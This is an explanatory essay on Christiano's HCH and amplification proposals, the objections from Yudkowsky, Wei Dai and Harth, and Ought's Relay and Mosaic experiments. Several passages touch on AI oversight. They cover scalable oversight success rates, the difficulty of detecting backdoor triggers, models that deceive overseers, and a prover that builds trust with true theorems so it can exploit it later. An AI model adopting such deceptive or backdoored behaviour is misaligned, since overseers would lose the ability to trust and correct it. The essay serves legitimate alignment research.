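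This standard differs from the three standards of superhuman ability, because a tree could outperform the best experts on every exam and still fail to notice what a particular program is hiding. Current systems are also far less reliable than dominance requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain of AI systems in which each one oversees a slightly stronger one. It measures oversight in four games and calculates how often the best such chain would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. (In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91%.) The calculated success rates were 51.7% in a debate game and roughly 9% to 14% in the other three, and they were lower against stronger systems.

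Dominance also concerns only what C knows now. A model may be disposed to behave badly in response to a rare signal without having a plan in any reasonable sense. Hubinger raised a related problem, in which training searches for ways to deceive the overseer and produces a model that is only a table of responses. It is hard to ascribe beliefs to a table, so the overseer would have to understand the training process as well as the finished model.

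Later theoretical work supports this concern. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied how well a defender can detect the input that triggers a backdoor in a program. They used a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs to show that no efficient defence works for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any fast computation on inputs of a given size. For small decision trees, however, defence is easier than learning the program from examples. Even with the complete program, an overseer may therefore be unable to find what its author hid, which is another reason to watch how the program was made.

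### Why a tree might dominate other reasoners

Christiano's case that a tree could meet this definition consists mostly of examples. In the easiest one, C searches for a program that answers a set of past questions correctly, and finds one that reasons from explicit assumptions, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." The workers in the tree can follow the program's reasoning and see how well these assumptions explain the past answers. If the assumptions explain the answers well, Bayes' theorem implies that they are probably true. The workers can then use them to reach the same conclusions as the program.

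A physical simulation is a harder case. Suppose C predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom, and the room contains Alice and Bob. C might contain the information that Alice is about to leave, although nothing in it refers to Alice. The tree has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the positions of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hoped that this would be little harder than finding the physical laws, because laws that explain facts about people must already encode part of the connection.

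His hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers. Among all the tables that satisfy certain rules, the program picks the one that maximises a particular formula. One entry is the forecast. The others could be estimates of how likely various pairs of facts are to be true together, but the facts are not labelled. If the forecasts are good, the other entries may also contain valuable knowledge, and the tree has to work out what they mean. Christiano thought the tree could look for an interpretation that explains both why the numbers satisfy the rules and why the forecasts come true, since one explanation for both is simpler than two separate ones.

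Christiano also considered programs that design better programs. If program f designs program g based on good reasons to expect g to work, a tree that understands f will also understand those reasons and can use them to understand g. He was fairly optimistic about this case, but much more worried about programs that "just work", like the one that fills in the table.

He called the discussion of the table "pretty speculative", and said he had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to it. The examples describe what a universal tree would have to do, but they don't show that workers with ten minutes each could do it. Searching for interpretations, in particular, might require someone to understand the whole program at once.

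### Keeping harmful messages away from the workers

The tree must also keep working for the person at the top. Christiano calls a worker *corrigible* if they are honest and cooperative, and try to help the group notice and correct its mistakes. An *attack* is a series of messages that makes a worker stop behaving this way, such as a clever argument that convinces them to sabotage the project. Ensembling helps little, since copies of one person tend to fall for the same argument.

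In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano looks for a way to combine workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He proposes that no worker should ever see anything complicated. Suppose reading the phrase "not playing solitaire" makes a worker go wrong. If a message contains this phrase, the tree can give each word to a different worker and let the others handle the sentence through pointers, so that nobody reads the whole phrase. This protects the workers even though none of them knows the phrase is dangerous.

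Christiano defines a question's complexity by imagining someone who picks questions at random by any sensible method. If the chance of picking question Q is μ(Q), the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q). With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of ten bits. Half the time, the person picks a question and then moves to one of its N subquestions at random. So the chance of picking a particular subquestion is at least the total probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2N.

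With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32. A subquestion is then simpler than its original question if the questions that could have led to it are, in total, at least 32 times as likely as the original. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion has to leave out roughly five bits of information about where it came from. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to an event. This could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" or many other questions.

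If every split makes questions simpler, the tree eventually reaches questions that are too simple to split. The workers are safe if even the simplest attack is more complex than those questions. The group is then harder to attack than any of its members, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

Christiano estimated how far testers could check this. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Looking for attacks deliberately might turn them up ten to a thousand times as often as picking questions at random, so a small team could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions (27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed worker, and fairly unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰ (100 bits). He didn't know where attacks would start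 between those two sizes.

The same limit restricts what workers can think about. Christiano described the result as an "impoverished" overseer who can respond only to the billion most common questions, which is the number of three-word sequences a 1,000-word vocabulary allows. Such a tree would have to translate a French sentence without any worker seeing all of it, so the translation would be worse. After enough rounds, the workers might know no French and could only suggest using a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, as long as the group could still learn from outside sources, including human experts.

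The threshold matters here too, but the worker is now weaker. The questions have to be complex enough for the group to be universal, yet simpler than the simplest attack, and there may be no level of complexity that meets both conditions. Christiano had a rough guess about the attacks but none about the threshold. If a suitable level exists, a table of human answers to all questions up to that level would be a "core" for reasoning, and a system that consulted the table often enough could become arbitrarily sophisticated. He thought that if amplification works, there is about an even chance it will use a core that researchers understand rather than a messy one learned from people.

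William Saunders concluded in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that researchers have to learn how to split tasks into such small pieces, both safely and capably, before they can use the method. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear his specific procedure for splitting questions this way couldn't work by itself.

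Even if every worker is safe, the group might not be. One worker might ask "What does the user want?" and another "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question is innocent, but together they can set up a search for the best way to achieve some goal, without anyone checking that the search will stay under the user's control. Persuasive but harmful ideas might also spread from worker to worker. A critic of the scheme added that if the tree can run any program, the right input could make it run a harmful one without corrupting any worker. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since reached a similar conclusion about splitting up a system in order to check it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that the pieces must be independent of one another as well as simple, because simple pieces could still "conspire".

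### Whose point of view?

Limiting the workers also causes a problem for the definition of universality, because dominance depends on the observer. If you know something that A doesn't, you can't trust A about everything, so A isn't universal from your point of view. In Christiano's example, engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. He thought this was acceptable, since the same is true of any product.

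A commenter found the requirement too strict, because A can't know a random number you have just thought of and so can't dominate anything. The commenter suggested a weaker condition: once you know A's beliefs, learning C's must not change your estimate. A reply gave a counterexample, roughly as follows. One envelope contains £2 and another contains £10, and both A and C know which is which. Only you know that you will get the second envelope. A thinks you are equally likely to get either, so it expects you to get £6. You then learn that C believes the second envelope contains £10, and you raise your estimate to £10, even though C knows nothing that A doesn't.

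Workers who can read only short, common questions lack much of what you know, so a tree of such workers can't be universal from your point of view. It could at best be universal from the point of view of someone who knows as little as they do. A commenter asked why anyone should trust that weaker point of view, since someone who holds it might miss a danger that is obvious to you.

Christiano replied with an example about chemistry. Suppose someone convinces you that if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to produce good outcomes. He thought you should be fairly reassured, even though the AI might cause a chemical accident that you, with your actual knowledge, could have predicted. The example is less reassuring if the missing knowledge is about deception, because an observer who lacks it would overlook the danger that the overseer is there to detect. Christiano agreed that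 a good definition would never lead to such a roundabout conclusion, and expected to replace this one before anyone relied on it. He granted that if a system was universal only from a weak point of view, "you may or may not be OK".

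## The objection from skill, insight and long study

Even if nobody restricts what workers read, none of them can study anything for long. Physicists spend years learning mathematics before they understand general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, a reader called cousin_it described a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask, and asked what the hardest problem it could solve was. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, said it depended on the person, but guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

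A tree with ten levels, counting the person at the top, has 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people. If each works for a day, together they have about three million years of thinking time. Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, and Einstein completed general relativity 231 years later, in 1915. To put in three million years over that period, 13,000 people would have had to think about the subject every day, which is probably far more work than mathematicians and physicists actually did.

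The tree has plenty of time in total, but cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The reader asked Christiano for a description of a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, and nobody in the thread gave one.

The time the tree takes depends on whether workers must ask their questions in sequence. If each worker asks all ten at once, the tree finishes within ten days. If each question depends on the previous answer, only one person can work at a time, and the tree takes the full three million years. Much of physics is like this, because you can't ask a useful question about curved space until you know what curvature is. The tree can still handle such a subject if workers pass each helper's notes to the next. It then behaves like a chain of a billion people who each work for a day and start from what the last person wrote.

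### Understanding that no one person has

Yudkowsky described a similar problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. In his example, each worker is clever but starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stops for good. He asked how any number of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks, without merely running a program that is smarter than they are.

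Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The slope, found with calculus, shows how the errors change when each parameter changes a little. Second derivatives show how the slope itself changes, but for a network with a million parameters they fill a table with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation calculates only the combined effect of the entries in one direction at a time, without writing out the table.

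Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no simple everyday analogy. You can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any analogy could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if one existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

When Yudkowsky asked what the tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while nobody sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use that understanding to order the food he likes.

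Yudkowsky's objection therefore allows that a tree might find the right answer, since workers who follow rules by rote can run any program. He doubts that their own understanding could guide the work. Either somebody in the tree understands the method, which takes more than a day, or nobody does, and then nobody can tell whether the tree is using it for good or harmful ends. Adding workers doesn't answer this objection, because it is about what is possible.

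Christiano replied that workers can divide up knowledge as well as labour. One worker can refer to "the theory that satisfies both A and B" while one helper handles A and another handles B. He argued that anything people can formalise can be divided among many workers in this way. In his view, intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach.

This is convincing for the use of calculus. To differentiate x² sin x, a worker can ask one helper for the derivative of x² and another for the derivative of sin x. The helpers answer 2x and cos x, and the worker uses the product rule to combine these into 2x sin x + x² cos x. None of them needs to know what a derivative is for. But the rules have to exist first, and the people in Christiano's relativity example start without them.

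### How much a successor can read

A chain of workers can develop new ideas only if each can catch up on the work of those before. Ought noted that workers in such a chain have to read and write their notes within the session.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists who think for a week each, one after another, would fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. The sceptic said such a failure would be surprising, and thought it plausible that large teams whose members had a week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. Catching up might take a day or two, which leaves most of the week for new work. But the sceptic thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't replace one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors".

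If a session lasts T hours and catching up takes r hours, the share left for new work is (T − r)/T. Someone who needs 12 hours to catch up has 70% of a 40-hour week left. In ten-minute sessions, catching up would take 72 sessions, and the person would forget everything between sessions.

Another commenter thought that even a week could be too short. A scientist might spend all of it digesting what others had done and then vanish, and the next scientist would do the same. In the formula, r has grown to equal T. Longer sessions would then help, but more scientists wouldn't. The objection is therefore that the tree can't do such work if the length of a session is fixed, and otherwise that the work would be expensive, because longer samples of human work cost more to collect.

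Christiano answered that no one has to read everything, because the workers can divide the reading. He asked for an example of scientific understanding that many short-lived people couldn't hold between them. The commenter was doubtful because ideas from different parts of a problem often inform one another. In a game like Go, what a player learns from one line of play can change how they judge another. Christiano replied that a worker on one branch can rerun the whole other branch as a subquestion. This lets ideas pass between branches, but it repeats a great deal of work.

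In 2018, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to split tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, he expected partial demonstrations, in which people would work out some branches in detail and leave others as stubs, filling these in only if a critic challenged them.

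Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said he thought not. He was happy with the progress on easier physics problems, but it had been much slower than he had hoped. He said this had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done.

### Skill that its owner can't explain

Some skills might not fit into notes. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's plan, pointed out that a learned skill may exist only in the connections of someone's brain, so they can use it only on the kind of material they learned it from. For example, a radiologist who has studied 50,000 chest X-rays may recognise a tumour only when she sees the whole image. If a tree cuts the image into small squares and gives each to a different copy of her, none of them can use the skill.

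Christiano agreed that the tree would then have to learn the skill again from scratch. If the skill depends on facts about the world, the tree also needs the data, such as the 50,000 X-rays, because he had never expected thinking alone to supply such facts. He cared whether people who had never trained in the skill would still be above the threshold, so that with enough time and data they could work out an explicit procedure that does the same job. On this view, the tree may be able to replace a skill it can't copy, though with a great deal of work. The argument doesn't show that an explicit procedure always exists.

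Alex Zhu tested this idea on an extreme case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results in his short life, most of them identities and equations. He credited his ability to his family goddess. Others have since proved nearly all his claims.

In a well-known story, Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a chain of fractions inside fractions, that gives the answer for streets of every length. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind".

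Zhu argued that a universal tree of people should know everything that an AI theorem prover reasoning like Ramanujan knows. He accepted that people reasoning in explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results, because mathematicians have done so. But he saw no reason to think they could reproduce the intuitions behind those results, and as far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

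A reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that such stories exaggerate the mystery, and showed how an experienced mathematician would approach the puzzle. The numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and the two sides of the street balance when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. The one needed here is for √2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Stopping at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on, and every second fraction solves the equation. The fraction 577/408 gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the street has 288 houses and x is 204.

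The reader thought that a mathematician who had spent hundreds or thousands of hours in that area might spot Pell's equation within a minute. The reader also quoted the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who had proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Ramanujan famously remarked from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³), but according to Berndt, he had written this in a notebook years earlier.

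If Berndt is right, Ramanujan's insights came from ordinary steps that other people could in principle repeat. That weakens the argument that a tree could never reach them. But a worker with ten minutes still hasn't had thousands of hours of practice, and may never think of Pell's equation.

Wei Dai raised a different difficulty. He thought a tree might work out how the theorem prover reasons and then reason the same way, but doubted it could do so efficiently. The work required might exceed the constant factor that Christiano hoped for, and even grow faster than any polynomial, because the workers might first have to untangle the program and develop new theories to explain why it works. A commenter suggested a less demanding alternative, in which the tree rejects any program it can't understand within a set amount of work. This might be safer, but it would lose the insights in the rejected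 programs.

Christiano also allowed a tree to rely on an intuition just because it works. If a theorem prover has been right 1,000 times, the workers can trust its next theorem without knowing how the prover found it. People often trust experts this way. This becomes a problem when the prover has information that its record doesn't reveal, such as a plan to earn trust with true theorems and exploit that trust later.

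### Having an idea and judging it

A tree can solve the puzzle for streets of 50 to 500 houses without Ramanujan's insight. The number of houses, n, has only 451 possible values, so 451 workers with calculators can each take one and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The worker given 288 finds that it is. The tree gets the right answer in minutes, but it doesn't find the method that works for every street.

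Christiano proposed a similar substitute for creative insight, in which many workers suggest ideas, perhaps at random, and others judge them. The number of suggestions needed depends heavily on how early the judges can recognise a good idea. Suppose a solution requires three ideas, each turning up once in a million suggestions. The tree needs about three million suggestions if the judges can recognise each idea as progress, but about 10¹⁸ attempts if they can recognise only the complete solution, because all three ideas then have to turn up together.

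One commenter objected that such a search could never be fast. Christiano replied that in his training plan, a larger search mostly adds rounds of amplification. With a branching factor of 100, 10¹⁸ attempts need only nine levels of helpers. This answers the objection only if models can faithfully learn each round. With real people, 10¹⁸ ten-minute attempts would take more than 80 trillion working years.

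Judging can also require long study. Checking a mathematical proof is relatively easy to split up, but the steps don't show whether the theorem is important. In 2011 and 2012, researchers were still finding deep results in number theory behind Ramanujan's passing comments about "simple properties" of his findings. Nobody had suspected these results for almost a century. A search may also turn up proposals that fool the judges, so Christiano thought the judging might need a much larger tree than the search.

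### Knowing what to ask

Judges who can recognise progress are useful only if somebody asks them about the right things. Rafael Harth argued that choosing the next question is a large part of thinking, and perhaps most of it. He observed that people already split problems when they think alone. To multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you might work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and add the results. To choose a present for a friend, you might ask what her hobbies are, realise that she would choose better equipment for them than you would, and then ask what she likes but knows little about.

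The second question a person asks can depend on what they learned from the first. Harth compared a person who thinks for a hundred years with a person at the top of a tree who has an hour. Both split the problem into smaller questions, but the first can switch between asking and solving millions of times, while the second can switch only as often as an hour allows.

Splitting a solution is much easier once somebody has found it. One of Harth's examples is a proof that if T is a 7 × 7 table of real numbers, T² + T + I is never "nilpotent". Here I is the table that leaves everything unchanged, and a table is nilpotent if multiplying it by itself enough times gives zero. Every such T has a direction in which it only stretches things by some real factor λ. In that direction, T² + T + I stretches things by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. This is always positive, so repeated multiplication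 never gives zero.

A teenager can check that last equation without having heard of nilpotent tables, but someone first had to think of looking for a direction that T only stretches. A person who doesn't yet understand the problem has no good way to choose that question over countless others.

Harth also gave a simple model. Let y measure how well someone understands a problem, and suppose they solve it when y reaches the problem's difficulty. If better understanding leads to better questions, each answer might raise y by a fixed fraction c. Starting from y = 1, understanding after t answers is then

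y = (1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose the person in the tree has time for 20 questions, and c is 0.1 for her because helpers give her complete answers. She reaches 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Someone working alone might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, so c is 0.0001. That person catches up after about 19,000 questions and reaches almost 500 million after 200,000. The person in the tree can't get past 6.7, however good her helpers are. Her helpers have the same limit, so they can't give her complete answers to questions harder than that either.

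She could ask a helper what to ask next. Harth doubted this would solve the problem, since finding the perfect question may be about as hard as finding the answer. Each time after the first, she would also have to explain everything she had learned so far. And a helper might discover something more important than the answer to her question, but leave it out because he doesn't know why she asked. Harth thought strong HCH could help with this missing context, but not with the other problems.

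The model leaves out the option of passing the problem and her notes to a helper, who can ask another 20 questions when hers are used up. If the notes preserved all her understanding, he would start at 6.7 and reach about 45, and the next helper would reach about 300, so the limit would disappear. But if he has to spend most of his hour working out what she meant, he may get no further than she did. Harth's objection therefore rules out solving the problem this way only if notes can't pass on enough understanding from one person to the next. Otherwise, it is an objection to how much work many handovers would take.

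Harth concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent unless it used brute force. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show a tree doing something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook, with workers who were new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before thinking the argument through, he would have said 50% to 60%. He wrote that a success would prove him wrong. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the replies to these objections rely on huge searches and long chains of notes, which an experiment with a few dozen people can't include.

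## Experiments in which people built an answer piece by piece

Ought began with much easier tasks than the textbook exercises in Harth's prediction. In autumn 2018, it ran two series of experiments in factored generation, or splitting up the work of producing an answer. In Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns on a puzzle and left notes for the next person. In Mosaic, people split reading questions into trees of smaller questions.

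Ought wanted to know how much harder a task becomes when the workers can't see the whole of it. One person can write out an entire tree of questions alone, but she remembers the other questions while she answers each one. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes a plan to divide the questions among about five people instead. At that point Ought had run only informal experiments with one person at a time, and thought it should already have tried a group.

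### Programming in ten-minute turns

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, came up with the idea for Relay after reading Christiano's writing on amplification. In his version, each player receives an email about a programming puzzle and has ten minutes to write the email that the next player will read. A player who can't solve the puzzle might list some approaches and ask others to investigate them. Shlegeris expected ten-second turns to be impossible and two-week turns to be quite a bit easier than ten-minute ones. He also expected the slowdown from short turns to depend on the task. When he built the visible part of an app, the next step was often obvious, and he thought short turns would less than double the time he needed. He expected a much greater slowdown if the previous programmer had a very different style.

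Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the games from September to November 2018, with advice from Owain Evans. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing short programs. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. For 100 there are 190,569,291, so a good solution counts them without listing them. One player could find a rule that builds the count from smaller totals, and another could turn the rule into code.

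The players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code. The first player received only the puzzle, and each later player also received everything earlier players had left. The game ended when someone's program produced the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

Everyone in Relay could therefore see the whole problem, but they had limited time to take it in. Relay tested a chain of workers, and whether notes can pass on enough understanding for the next person to continue. Harth's objection depends on whether notes can do this.

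In total, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought had reported 98 users, 47 hours and four solutions in December 2018. Those 47 hours consisted of 281 turns, an average of seven per puzzle and fewer than three per person.

Four out of 40 is a better result than it seems, because many puzzles would have received too little work even if handovers had taken no time. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Dividing the players' 48 hours evenly would have given each puzzle 72 minutes, but fifteen puzzles had five turns or fewer, which is at most 50 minutes.

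The four examples below give a rough comparison of relay times with the solo estimate of 20 to 90 minutes, which covers the puzzles as a group. The relay times assume that every turn lasted the full ten minutes.

| Puzzle | Turns | Relay time | Relay time divided by solo time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | 0.3 to 1.5 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | More than 0.8 to 3.5 | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
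| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | More than 1.4 to 6.5 | Unsolved, with an answer that was off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | More than 4.6 to 20.5 | Unsolved because of a bug |

Only the time for Prize Strings is the time it took to solve a puzzle. The others are the times at which people stopped trying, so they show only that a relay needs longer than that. If one person would take 90 minutes to solve Empty Chairs, the relay's 70 minutes wouldn't show that it was faster, because it never finished. Looking only at the solved puzzles would also be misleading, because they are probably the ones that suit a relay best.

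The Pandigital Step Numbers puzzle gives the most information about how much extra time a relay takes. Even if one person would have needed the full 90 minutes, the relay took more than four times as long and still didn't finish. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that Relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than the usual way of solving such puzzles.

### What players could pass on

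In the Prize Strings puzzle, a school gives prizes for attendance. A child loses the prize by being late more than once or absent three days in a row, and the task is to count the different 30-day records that would still win. A program can count them one day at a time by tracking whether the child has been late and how many days in a row the child has just missed, which gives only six combinations. A player can explain this in a few sentences, which may be why the players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

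The Pandigital Step Numbers problem is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program tracked which digits a number had already used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the 41st player finished.

The smallest number that meets the conditions is 9876543210. Its 9 appears only at the start, so a program with this bug would reject it. It is the only ten-digit number that qualifies, so anyone who ran the program on ten-digit numbers would probably have got 0 instead of 1 and known that something was wrong. But a new player had ten minutes in total, and had to understand both the puzzle and a long program before thinking of such a test. Ought also noted that when the other players are strangers, it's hard to be confident that no earlier player introduced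 a bug.

One participant later said that their turns varied a lot. Sometimes they understood the puzzle quickly and could follow the solution so far. Other times they opened a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few turns they spent the whole ten minutes reading and had no time to restate the problem for the next player.

The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific next step. For one puzzle about primes, that step was to write code that quickly checks whether a number is prime. A programmer can do this in ten minutes without knowing what the number is for. The earlier player had created a self-contained subtask, though the game didn't require it. Finding a bug was much harder to separate from the rest of the work, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

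Players gradually learned to write for one another. Some labelled their notes with square brackets or crossed out old ones so that others could see what to skip. Ought also found it helpful to restate the problem more simply, write tests for parts of the program, and keep a list that separated tasks ready to start from those that still needed to be made concrete. In the puzzle Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, several players spent their turns only cleaning up the document. One reader suggested having one player in every few do only cleanup. A participant replied that players in at least one game had already thought of this and written it into their notes.

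Players can easily undervalue work that helps the next player, since someone who spends ten minutes tidying notes gets no closer to a solution. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to understand that they should improve the next player's position instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. Most people played fewer than three times, so many of them probably never understood this.

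Goldhaber drew two lessons about software. Players should be able to hide details that the next person doesn't need, as in an outline with collapsible sections. They should also decide what a subtask should return before handing it over. If the request is for "a function that takes a number and returns true if it is prime", the next player knows when the work is finished, and a later player can use the result without reading the code.

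He didn't think Relay provided much evidence about factored cognition in general. The groups found the puzzles difficult, but he couldn't tell whether this was because of the choice of puzzles, the mix of people or the software. The volunteers' skill at Project Euler puzzles also varied so much that some couldn't have solved them alone with any amount of time. Ought started games with regular teams to deal with these problems, but later decided not to continue Relay.

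### A bleaker account, and a prediction

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, heard about Relay from someone who had played. He expected the experiment to fail because he thinks companies are bad at splitting up intellectual work. He remembered the turns as five minutes long, though he wasn't sure. In his retelling, the shared document was mostly useless. Players used up their turns trying to catch up and kept repeating work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

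Wentworth thought this story basically matched the official account, and it does match the low number of solutions and the participant's description of ten-page documents. But Goldhaber and Evans also described players who built on earlier work, as in Prize Strings, and they didn't mention anyone who solved puzzles alone. Wentworth's account is second-hand, and he presented it in what he called an uncharitable rant, so it deserves less weight than theirs where the two differ.

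It is still plausible that one player solved the puzzle alone, given how much the players varied in skill. If most of the four solutions came about this way, Relay would be even weaker evidence for factored cognition than it seems, because a long chain would work mainly by being more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle in ten minutes. Such a chain wouldn't meet even the first standard, since one of its members did the task in one session.

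Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted something similar before anyone played. He was responding to Shlegeris's suggested puzzle, which asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. Shlegeris was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Shah expected a relay to be more than 50 times slower, taking over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 turns, because explaining things is hard even when the listener is a copy of yourself, and harder when it is someone else.

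Shah first guessed that a relay would never solve this puzzle unless it included an expert who could solve it in under ten minutes. He added that this must be too pessimistic, because players might develop clever strategies, but he expected that to take a long time. He was more hopeful about puzzles that take one person 45 minutes, but thought the fifth player might still ignore the first four, work out the answer and leave instructions for others to turn it into code.

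The results broadly fit this prediction, but they don't test the figure of 50. A puzzle that takes one person an hour would take 300 turns at that rate, and the longest chain had 41. The chains in Relay were too short to show whether the method is ten times slower or 50 times slower.

Shah's prediction was pessimistic, but he was still more optimistic than Wentworth about trees of AI models. He thought, without much confidence, that the players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a good procedure in advance. A thousand people would each have to learn to follow such a procedure, whereas a developer whose workers are all copies of one model has to do the training only once. Wentworth accepted this point, but argued that if so much depends on a good procedure, testing one on people should be a high priority. Shah also said he would have been significantly more optimistic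 about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder puzzles.

### Splitting reading questions into trees

Mosaic matched the theory more closely because workers saw only their own part of the tree. Ought had planned to have a person hand out the questions, but this turned out to be harder than expected, so Zak Miller, a web developer, wrote a scheduler to do it. The scheduler stopped two people from working in the same workspace at once and divided people evenly among the main questions. It also waited for the answers to subquestions before sending anyone back to the parent question.

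Over about two months in late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online trials. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. In all but one trial, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. In every trial except the last, they worked under time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

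Suppose workers have 90 seconds each, and the question is why the author mentions a flood in a 700-word passage. At 240 words a minute, a worker could read only 360 words, with no time left to write. So the worker at the top might leave the passage unopened and ask which paragraph mentions the flood. Another worker could then open that paragraph and say what point the flood supports, without seeing the four possible answers. A third could receive this point and the four answers, and choose the best fit. Mosaic had pointers, which let people send a paragraph without reading it themselves.

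Workers divided a budget of time among their subquestions. An hour, for example, is enough for 40 workspaces of 90 seconds. If the first worker uses one of them and divides the rest equally among three subquestions, each subquestion gets 19½ minutes, which is enough for the worker who receives it and 12 more. A worker whose question turns out to be easy has to choose between using the remaining time to check the answer and giving it back for others to use. Ought's participants discussed rules for such cases, but not everyone agreed on them and followed them yet.

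Ought came to think that 90-second limits made people frantic and might make the task harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much text could enter and leave a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. A 700-word passage has about 4,200 characters, so under that limit at least 11 workers would be needed to read it once. Each could think about their few lines for as long as they liked, but none would know the whole passage.

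A text limit is arguably a better test of whether people can work without the big picture, because it doesn't also test how well they work in a hurry. But without a time limit, someone might spend an hour thinking about 400 characters, so the experimenter has to record how long people take. Otherwise, it's unclear whether a tree of ten-minute workers could do the same.

### Oracles

Participants in Ought's trials finished only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought thought they could have answered many or all of them with more time. Its solution was to add oracles, people with unlimited time and full background information who answer some of the subquestions directly.

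For example, if participants in a tree need to know which paragraph mentions a flood, an oracle who has read the passage can tell them. People could clearly split up a search for the word "flood", so watching them do it would waste time. The other participants can then concentrate on parts where it isn't clear that splitting will work, such as deciding whether the author is being ironic.

Letting an oracle answer some of the questions makes experiments much cheaper, but a success then shows less. Suppose an oracle supplies three of the five answers a tree needs. Unless other workers in short sessions could have supplied those three answers, the experiment hasn't shown that such workers can solve the problem. Someone has to judge in advance which questions are easy to split, and may be wrong. A question about the tone of one sentence might look easy to an oracle who has read the whole passage,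 but be impossible for a worker who has seen only that sentence.

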